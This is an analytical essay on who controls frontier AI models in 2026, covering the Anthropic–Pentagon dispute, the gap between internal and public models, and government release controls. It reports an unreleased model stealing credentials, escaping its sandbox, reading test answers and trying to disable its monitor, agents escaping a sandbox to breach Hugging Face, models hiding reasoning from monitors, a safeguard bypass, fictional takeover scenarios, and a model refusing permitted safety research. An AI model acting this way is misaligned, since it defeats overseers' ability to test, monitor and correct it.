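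The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of a conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon over restrictions on the use of Claude. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

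Anthropic's refusal resembled a soldier's, but it was a weaker check. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. An indispensable helper can stop a plot by refusing, but Anthropic was not indispensable if the government could find one other supplier that agreed.

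The government's position also had a basis in democratic principle. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, insisting that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, not a technology company. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. A company that could switch off any military operation it disliked would itself be a small group with dangerous power. A demand for permission to do anything lawful also does not prove that officials were planning an abuse.

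Two courts have reached opposite rulings under different laws. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although it accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier's power to restrict how its product works can be a security risk even if the supplier means well. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive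 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The public could already use Claude, so wider access would not have settled any of this. The government's advantage in surveillance comes from the data it can collect and its authority to act on what it finds.

### The case for few holders

The opposing view is that a few holders are easier to restrain than many. Inspectors can visit a dozen large data centres, but not every computer that runs a downloaded model. Agreements are also easier to keep among a few parties. If each party keeps a promise to pause with 95% probability, three parties all keep it 86% of the time, and thirty parties only 21%. A large agreement is fragile for the same reason that a large plot is. A few leading developers could slow down together without any of them falling behind, but if there were dozens, each would have reason to suspect that another was cheating.

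States might also restrain each other through threats. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. The forecast is that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone developed AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. They would therefore stop the rival with cyberattacks on its data centres or physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. As with nuclear deterrence, the threat alone might keep each side from trying.

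Such deterrence works best with a few large, visible projects, since nobody can deter thousands of hidden ones. But it still favors having several holders who watch each other rather than a monopoly. It gives little protection against a group that uses its model to take over its own country, unless foreign governments notice and intervene.

A single international project would go further. Member states would build the most advanced models together and prohibit anyone else from doing so. None of them would have to race, and the project could pause whenever a test went badly. But no outside rival could notice or resist an abuse, so preventing one would depend heavily on the project's internal rules. Members could, for example, require several governments to approve each use of the strongest model and station their own inspectors at the project's data centres. If one member controlled the site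 and the staff, it could ignore those rules and have the world's only frontier model to itself.

Most of these arguments are about who can train a model or copy its weights, and apply much less to who can use one. Three developers could serve a billion customers through hosted access, and inspectors would still have only three developers to visit. Wide use conflicts with limiting how many organizations hold such models mainly when public release helps others build their own, for example through distillation.

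### Public access as a remedy

A small group finds it harder to take anyone by surprise when the public has the same model. Legislators and journalists know what the model can do because they use it. Opposition parties can use it to secure their networks, and lawyers can use it to search thousands of pages of government records for signs of abuse.

The group may still have much more computing power. At list prices, someone with $20 a month would need centuries to pay for a research run that a lab could finish in three days. A government also has tax records, intercepted messages and the legal authority to arrest people. The public's version of the model usually has stricter filters, and the provider can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 under a government directive. A leader could issue a similar order to take the model away from critics while the government kept its own access.

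Public access would also help other plotters. A militia or a faction of army officers without skilled planners and programmers could pay for AI agents instead, so fewer people could betray it. Safeguards on hosted models might catch some of these groups, and most would have less data and authority than a faction inside a government, but there are many more of them.

P is therefore smaller than the total harm expected from exclusive access. In the earlier example with invented numbers, P was 1.5, so wide access lowered expected harm by half a unit. If exclusive access would cause 1.5 units of harm but public release would prevent only a third of it, P is 0.5, and wide access raises expected harm by half a unit.

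### Access for institutions that can check power

A developer could instead share its strongest models with institutions that have the authority or skill to stop an abuse. This might mean giving access to only a few thousand people, all with known identities, so the added risk of misuse would be small.

| Institution | What it can do that ordinary users cannot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Summon officials, demand records, cut funding, change the law | Its majority may support the leader it should restrain |
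| Courts | Order an agency or company to stop | They act slowly and often defer to the government on security |
| Auditors | Examine confidential records and test unreleased models | They may depend on the people they audit for access or pay |
| Rival AI firms | Test a model with comparable expertise and computing power | They may want the same government contracts |

The Pentagon case illustrates the courts' weakness. Anthropic waited six months for the California judgment. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A group trying to seize power could do so in far less than six months, and might well act during a war.

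Institutions may learn more from records of how officials use a model than from the model itself. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. An inspector who could read them and report to Congress would be much better able to discover illegal surveillance than millions of Claude subscribers would.

Giving every institution the same model would be dangerous if somebody at the developer had secretly trained it to serve one person. Judges and legislators would then be taking advice from a model trained to serve the plotters. Auditors can detect covert persuasion from a chatbot's answers, but a hidden loyalty might not affect any answer until the plot began, so auditors would also need to examine how the developer trained the model. Institutions could reduce the danger by using models from several developers.

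Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to impose limits, as Anthropic found when Hegseth pointed to its competitors. A legislature could avoid this problem by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude the same uses for every supplier, so no company could win business by dropping the limits.

None of these institutions would help much if a leader had already taken control of the legislature, the courts and the auditors. Journalists and opposition parties would then depend on whatever AI they could still use, and the government could order a hosted service to cut them off. The government would have much more trouble taking away open weights they had already downloaded to their own computers. This permanence would protect them from their government, though it also makes open weights dangerous in the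 hands of a terrorist.

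## The gap between internal and public models

The company that trains a frontier model is usually the first small group to have exclusive use of it. Its staff may work with the model for months before anyone outside can. The internal–public gap is the difference between what the staff have and what the public has. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the AI Futures notes blog, argues that well-meant delays to public release widen this gap and may do more harm than good.

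### The argument against delaying only the release

The post is mainly about AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes power either for goals no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group. It describes AI development as a loop. A company lets a model do AI research internally, and the model helps build a more capable successor, which the company then releases. If the successor wants to take over and can, it does. If not, the company puts it to work on research and the loop repeats.

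The post argues that holding each model back until it passes testing, as a way to prevent a catastrophe after release, comes too late. A model that fully automates AI research can shape how its successor is trained, so the successor's goals depend on the first model's. If the first model is misaligned, the second probably will be too.

The post's example comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast. An AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, more than two years after people lost their chance to intervene.

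The post doubts that a company could keep such a model from the public forever. The model might fake good behaviour and pass its tests, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Competitors would pressure the company to sell something so useful. The model might also escape, or somebody might steal it. The post concedes that a model needs more capability to take over from inside a company than after a public release. Holding a model back must therefore prevent a takeover within some range of capability, but a company that keeps building stronger models will soon exceed that range.

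The table illustrates the argument with invented numbers. In this example, a lab needs four months to build each generation with help from the previous one, and the fifth generation is capable of a takeover.

| Policy | Fifth generation exists in the lab | Newest generation the public has by then |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | Month 20 | Fifth |
| Release four months late | Month 20 | Fourth |
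| Release a year late | Month 20 | Second |
| Immediate release, and the lab waits four months before using each model for research | Month 36 | Fifth |

If a lab delays the release, the dangerous model still arrives on the same date, but legislators, outside researchers and voters can see only an older, weaker model at that point. The last policy does postpone the dangerous model, though by less than the table shows if the lab keeps working with older models while it waits.

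The post therefore recommends that companies not delay public deployment "unless you also slow down AI development and internal deployment". A company could delay a model's public release and still follow this recommendation if it paused its own use of the model for as long as the delay lasted.

### How large the gap is

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's staff had it 42 days before the first Glasswing partners did and 105 days before the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class. The government's export control directive cut off public access to Fable 5 after three days, which is why the post still described the Mythos class as unreleased after four months. Later models have clear release dates, but it is unclear when internal use began.

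| Model | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | 7 April, to selected partners |
| Fable 5 | Start unclear | 9 June, suspended on 12 June and later restored |
| GPT-6 Astra | Start unclear, but long enough for OpenAI to change its plans | By 5 September |
| Fable 5.1 | Start unclear | September |
| Fable 5.2 | Start unclear, but Anthropic's engineers used it before release | 9 November |
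| Research versions of Claude | By 10 August | Some still unreleased in late November |

A lag in months is a poor measure of how much capability the public is missing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares two versions of an index that combines many benchmarks. Outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months. While waiting for a Mythos-class model, the public could therefore have been missing either an ordinary improvement or an unusually large one.

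The faster a lab improves its models, the more a given lag matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on this speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. At twice the pace, a 105-day lag contains as much progress as 210 days did before. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, which would make the same lag worth 116 to 305 days. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models.

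METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August report that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In April, Anthropic had described that threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, and had judged that Mythos Preview fell short of it, with less confidence than for any earlier model. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 also fell short. Mowshowitz objected that METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9. The dispute is partly about measurement, because progress on tasks with clear answers may overstate progress on the rest of research.

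*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. His team's productivity rose so much that it brought some plans forward by six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. Models in 2026 did much of the work of building their successors, but people still chose the tasks and steered the agents, so this was not the full automation that the post's argument about inherited goals depends on.

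If research did become fully automated, a short lag between internal and public models could matter a great deal. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, expects public models to trail internal ones by three to six months. It illustrates the effect with a forecasting model's figures for how many times faster AI makes software research.

| Date in the forecast | With the lab's newest model | With a model three months older | With a model six months older |
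|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

With a three-month lag, the lab works 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028 and about 20 times as fast eleven months later. These numbers are speculative, and according to the post, they probably overstate the gap, because outsiders would often do work that AI speeds up less than it does programming. But they show why a delay that was harmless in 2025 might not be a few years later.

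### What unreleased models did in late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, states that certain zeros of a mathematical function all lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the known minimum share of these zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

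On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it as millions of lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that the team behind Lean checked and confirmed the proof. It also mentions 722 mathematical manuscripts that another unreleased model produced and OpenAI published in October.

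Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 11 days before Alpöge's announcement, but he had used an unreleased version. Nobody outside the company knows whether Fable 5.2 could have found the proof with the same computing time and the same mathematician, so the episode doesn't measure the gap. It does show that the public may first hear of a capability when a company chooses to announce a result it got by using that capability.

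Two weeks later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a more dangerous discovery in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

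The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, three days before the companies identified themselves, US agencies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptographic systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

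This is the best case so far for holding something back. If anyone could have asked a public model for the same attack, criminals might have had it while much of the internet still relied on the old algorithms, because replacing cryptography is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now, and have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

It also illustrates why critics worry about the gap. For some period, a few people at two companies, and later some officials, knew of weaknesses in systems that everyone else trusted. Outsiders can't tell how long this lasted, because the companies are withholding their methods and exact timelines. Since two labs made the discovery independently, a third could make it too, and according to the statement, "American labs are not the only research labs".

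Protecting the public in this case required keeping one discovery secret and limiting one ability, but not necessarily withholding the models. Both companies are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. If such safeguards work, a company could release a model for other purposes while the world replaces its encryption.

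### Incidents before release

An unreleased model can also cause harm outside the company developing it. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 came mainly from a model that OpenAI was testing internally. Huxiu describes hundreds of agents escaping a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and then breaking into the platform. METR has since investigated how the agents reasoned and worked together. A rule that applied only at public release would not have protected Hugging Face.

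Huxiu also relays an account from people at Anthropic about an unreleased Opus-class model. To get a high score on a difficult test, the model stole login credentials, broke out of its sandbox and attacked the testing system to read the answers. It then tried to switch off the program that monitored it. The account is anonymous and second-hand, but it is consistent with the system card for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic disclosed rare cases where its models took clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer ones where they seemed to deliberately hide them.

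The same document gives a reason to doubt tests that rely on a model's cooperation. Anthropic discovered late in its evaluation that it had risked underestimating what the model could do and overestimating how reliably it could monitor the model's written reasoning. Monitoring has since become harder. In tests reported by Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time when told to control its visible reasoning, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with this ability could more easily hide bad intentions from its testers, which supports the claim that a release test may fail when it matters most.

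However, the intrusion and the cheating happened during testing, and a company has to test a model before it can responsibly release it. Earlier public release would not have made Hugging Face safer. These incidents are a strong argument for better containment and limits on internal use, but a much weaker one for quick release.

### What a delay can still achieve

The AI Futures post rates the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models as quite low and argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. It gives little weight to smaller attacks, though many of them can do great damage without amounting to a catastrophe. It also predates the cryptography discoveries, and an immediate, unrestricted release of the models behind them would be much harder to defend.

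The post even describes a strategy that might work better than quick release against near-term misuse. A company could keep its public models well behind its internal ones and give defenders constant access to the better models. This would be expensive and require discipline. If the company later gave in and released a much stronger model, society would face a sudden jump in capability that it had not prepared for.

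A harder objection is that public release also speeds up rivals' research. If early access to Astra moved OpenAI's plans forward by six months, releasing it may have done something similar for competitors, who can distil a public model or use it to automate their own research. Either way, dangerous models arrive sooner, and the leading company has a smaller lead and so less time to be cautious. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this harm but estimates neither.

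Anthropic has tried to avoid the problem with safeguards that stop Fable from helping to develop frontier models. These would let the public use the model while denying rivals some of its value for research. But release would then do less to narrow the gap between internal and public models, because the company uses the withheld ability to extend its lead.

Last, the post concedes that delaying release might be a first step towards slowing development. There is some evidence for this. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security work, and Amodei's new essay on pacing proposes legal limits on using new models for research. But other events, including the incidents, came between the Mythos restriction and these steps, so nobody can say that the restriction led to them. METR's figures also show that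 Anthropic's development was accelerating in the year it withheld Mythos. According to the post, a company that defends a delay as a first step should acknowledge that this is the plan.

### Whether outside researchers would be enough

A company could release a model early only to independent safety researchers. AI Futures guesses that this would miss most of the benefits of public release. Researchers could study the model's goals and look for signs of deception, but a few hundred of them under confidentiality agreements would not give voters or legislators direct experience of what AI can do. The release also would not spread power much more widely.

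*Model access for third-parties* argues that outside researchers could use the newest model to do safety research as well as examine it, and that philanthropists could pay for billions of dollars' worth of this research. The post suggests that equal access might help more than a tenfold increase in outside organisations' staff. One reader added that most good safety researchers will probably be outside the leading company when their work matters most. Only one company can be in the lead, and it may restrict its best model to a small part of its own staff.

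How much early access can replace public release therefore depends on the danger. A small number of skilled researchers with deep access would probably be more useful than millions of ordinary users for finding out whether a model is misaligned before it helps to build its successor. They might want to fine-tune the model or examine its internal workings, which a subscription doesn't allow. But they would be a poor substitute for public release in helping society prepare or keeping power dispersed.

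In 2026, outside researchers often lacked this depth of access. In the comments below the post, a researcher who works on methods for controlling AI wrote that cyber safeguards had been a huge problem for their work and that Fable refused an even broader range of it. Another commenter said that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have a version of Fable without the restrictions on AI research. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, OpenAI let METR test a version without safeguards.

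Researchers also need to be able to publish what they find. METR saw more of Anthropic's internal evidence than almost any other outsider, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative, saying this would keep useful information from competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and state its main conclusions. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, which is a weaker check than trying the model themselves.

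### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November 2026, some people at the leading companies had begun to consider extending the delay indefinitely. Mills, writing for Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

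One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Customers would still benefit through products for business, science or mathematics, as Claude Security's customers already benefit from Mythos. But nobody outside the company could examine the model freely, and the company could keep using it to build the next one. The reasoning in the AI Futures post implies that this would be the worst form of delay, because the gap would never close.

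Anthropic disagreed that this would be enough. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. Several insiders in Huxiu's account considered internal testing and use as dangerous as release. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Those requirements could widen the gap unless they also slow internal use.

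Commercial pressure may prevent a permanent restriction on public access. In mid-2026, *Model access for third-parties* gave perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last on general sale. A reader asked how companies could keep increasing revenue without selling better models. The author replied that they could find many more customers for the existing models and show new ones to investors in private.

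The opposite approach is to make a company release a model before using it for research. A footnote in the AI Futures post recommends this for models that are nearly or fully able to automate AI research. It acknowledges that internal use may help a company assess a model's alignment, but suggests trying the model first in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

Two proposals from late 2026 would require labs to wait before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, without requiring the lab to release the model. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), a podcast host's essay of 2 December, proposes that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days.

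If Patel's rule had been in force in 2026, Anthropic could not have used a Mythos-class model for research until 7 September, 90 days after the launch of Fable 5, even if the days of the suspension counted toward the 90. Its staff had been using one since 24 February, 195 days earlier. The rule would have given Anthropic a strong reason either to release the model much sooner or to do without it.

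That incentive is also the rule's main danger, because a company eager to start the 90 days might release a model before its safeguards were ready. Regulators would also have to decide whether a filtered release counts. If Fable refuses to help outsiders with frontier AI research, the public has the model but can't learn what it does in that research, the role that matters most to the AI Futures argument. And somebody would have to check which models a lab's agents were using, which even METR could not examine without restriction.

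The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses would be a hard test of Patel's rule. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to release them with safeguards strong enough to block such attacks, or else keep them out of research on their successors. According to the AI Futures footnote, it may be too risky even to train a model that would be unacceptably dangerous to deploy at all, because the finished model could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

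## Governments deciding who gets access

Only a government could enforce a rule like Patel's across the whole industry. By the time he proposed it, the US government had spent six months influencing who could use new models, but it had intervened mostly when models were released. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers, and OpenAI limited a model to about 20 organisations at the White House's request.

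### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), assigns the decision about which models are "covered frontier models" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive US networks. The director bases the decision on a classified test of a model's hacking ability and does not consider its skill at biology or its tendency to evade human control.

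Under the order, the developer of a covered model can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners." The developer can work with officials to choose these partners. The order doesn't limit how long they can have the model before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than a month. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* instead describes the 30 days as a period before public release.

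The order also tries to widen access for some defenders. It instructs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

The order's best-known clause provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the order in the Senate the next day as "a very good balance between innovation and safety" (FedScoop, 2026).

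### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders on 9 June. On 12 June a US government directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to switch off both models for all customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too.

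The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds the legal reasoning novel. The department had previously controlled model weights or source code, not the model itself. In the letter, it also treated use of the model through an API as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on remote computers was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

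One of the letter's two legal grounds was a rule against supplying the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the demonstration, even the small Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the bypass gave the researchers nothing they couldn't have got from models already on sale.

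The US government restored access in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on general sale the next day.

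### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The White House's cyber and science policy offices asked it to start with a small group while the government tested the model, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for a month but had not expected them to approve each customer or to allow only about 20 at launch, according to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026).

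OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders, developers and partners abroad. It said it was accepting the restriction as the surest route to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a wider release, but its complaint about defenders also has merit, since it had found the model better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

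CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced the general release and began expanding the preview to other countries. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the first partners.

### The framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive reports of flaws, rank them and coordinate checks, but gave no figures. GOLD EAGLE could be very useful if it works. Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than people could confirm and repair them, and a clearinghouse can stop several organisations from duplicating work on the same flaws.

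The rules for reviewing new models followed at the start of August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported some details after officials met leading technology companies on 4 August. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

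Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text on 1 September. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right then asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, Democrats in Congress pressed for answers. On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it would release none of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

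The government had to describe each record it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is seven pages long and dates from 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first message dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The last dates from 17 September, long after GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 had gone on general sale, which means officials were still approving early users after the June emergency had ended.

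The remaining record is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its document on the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government could keep the records secret. Officials also help Anthropic review applications for the highest tier of its cyber programme, which opened in October.

### How a voluntary process can work as a licence

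A voluntary process can control releases if the government can punish companies in another way. The executive order creates no licence, but it leaves export controls and other laws in place. Ten days after signing it, the government showed it could use export controls to take a model off the market within hours. When OpenAI made its decision on 26 June, Fable 5 had been unavailable for two weeks and nobody knew when it would return.

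Suppose each day without sales costs a company the same amount, and that refusing a requested delay of d days brings a ban of b days with probability q. Complying is then cheaper whenever

q > d / b

OpenAI's delay lasted 13 days. If the company had expected a 19-day ban, the time from Fable 5's suspension to its return, complying would have made sense only if a ban was at least 68% likely. If it had feared a 90-day ban, a 14% chance would have been enough. Uncertainty about how long a ban would last makes a request much harder to refuse, even if officials make no threat. A sudden ban also does more harm per day than a delay, because it interrupts customers who already rely on the model.

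Anthropic got its models back on terms that also resembled a licence. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

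| Part of a licensing system | Counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The NSA's classified test of hacking ability |
| Inspection | Government access before release |
| Permission | Approval of early customers, then talks about general release |
| Conditions | Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department |
| Revocation | Lutnick's power to restore export controls |
| Published criteria | None |
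| Right of appeal | None under the order, which creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court |

The administration rejects this description. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a source said that OpenAI had received a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The official's account of the order is correct, but law firms had begun to advise clients to plan for review anyway. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider adding up to 30 days to their release schedules, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the voluntary steps could become "de facto compliance expectations".

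### The government's reasons

A government has good reasons to want a say in the release of a model like Mythos 5. It may have secret intelligence about which foreign services are looking for such a tool and which American networks are weakest. A company has no right to that information and may have a financial interest in releasing its model quickly. The government is also responsible for the power grids and hospitals that an attacker might target, whoever built the model.

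By 12 June, officials had heard that somebody had got around the safeguards between the public and one of the world's best hacking models. They could not have known immediately how widely the method worked. If it had worked for attacks in general, every day of access might have been dangerous. A hosted model can be switched off while experts investigate. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning, but thinks public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

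Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. But it objected to an order that gave no specific reason and was followed by verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company argued that models probably can't be made perfectly resistant to bypasses at present, so a government that recalled a model for every narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases.

To avoid this, Anthropic has proposed that developers and governments judge a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon method would have scored low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same. But Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, several of which sell its models, so officials would still need tests that did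 not come from the companies.

Secrecy has a security purpose too. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and an attacker who knew the trusted partners could try to steal their accounts. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is plausible for the benchmark questions and the list of partners, but it is a weaker reason for withholding procedural details such as how long a review takes or how a company can contest a decision.

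### Secret criteria and political leverage

On 26 June, Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration had in effect created compulsory licensing, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration itself. A company then can't tell which safeguards would satisfy officials, so it may spend months on the wrong ones or agree to whatever they ask. Ball now works for OpenAI, but Anthropic's experience supports his point, since the letter of 12 June did not explain what was wrong.

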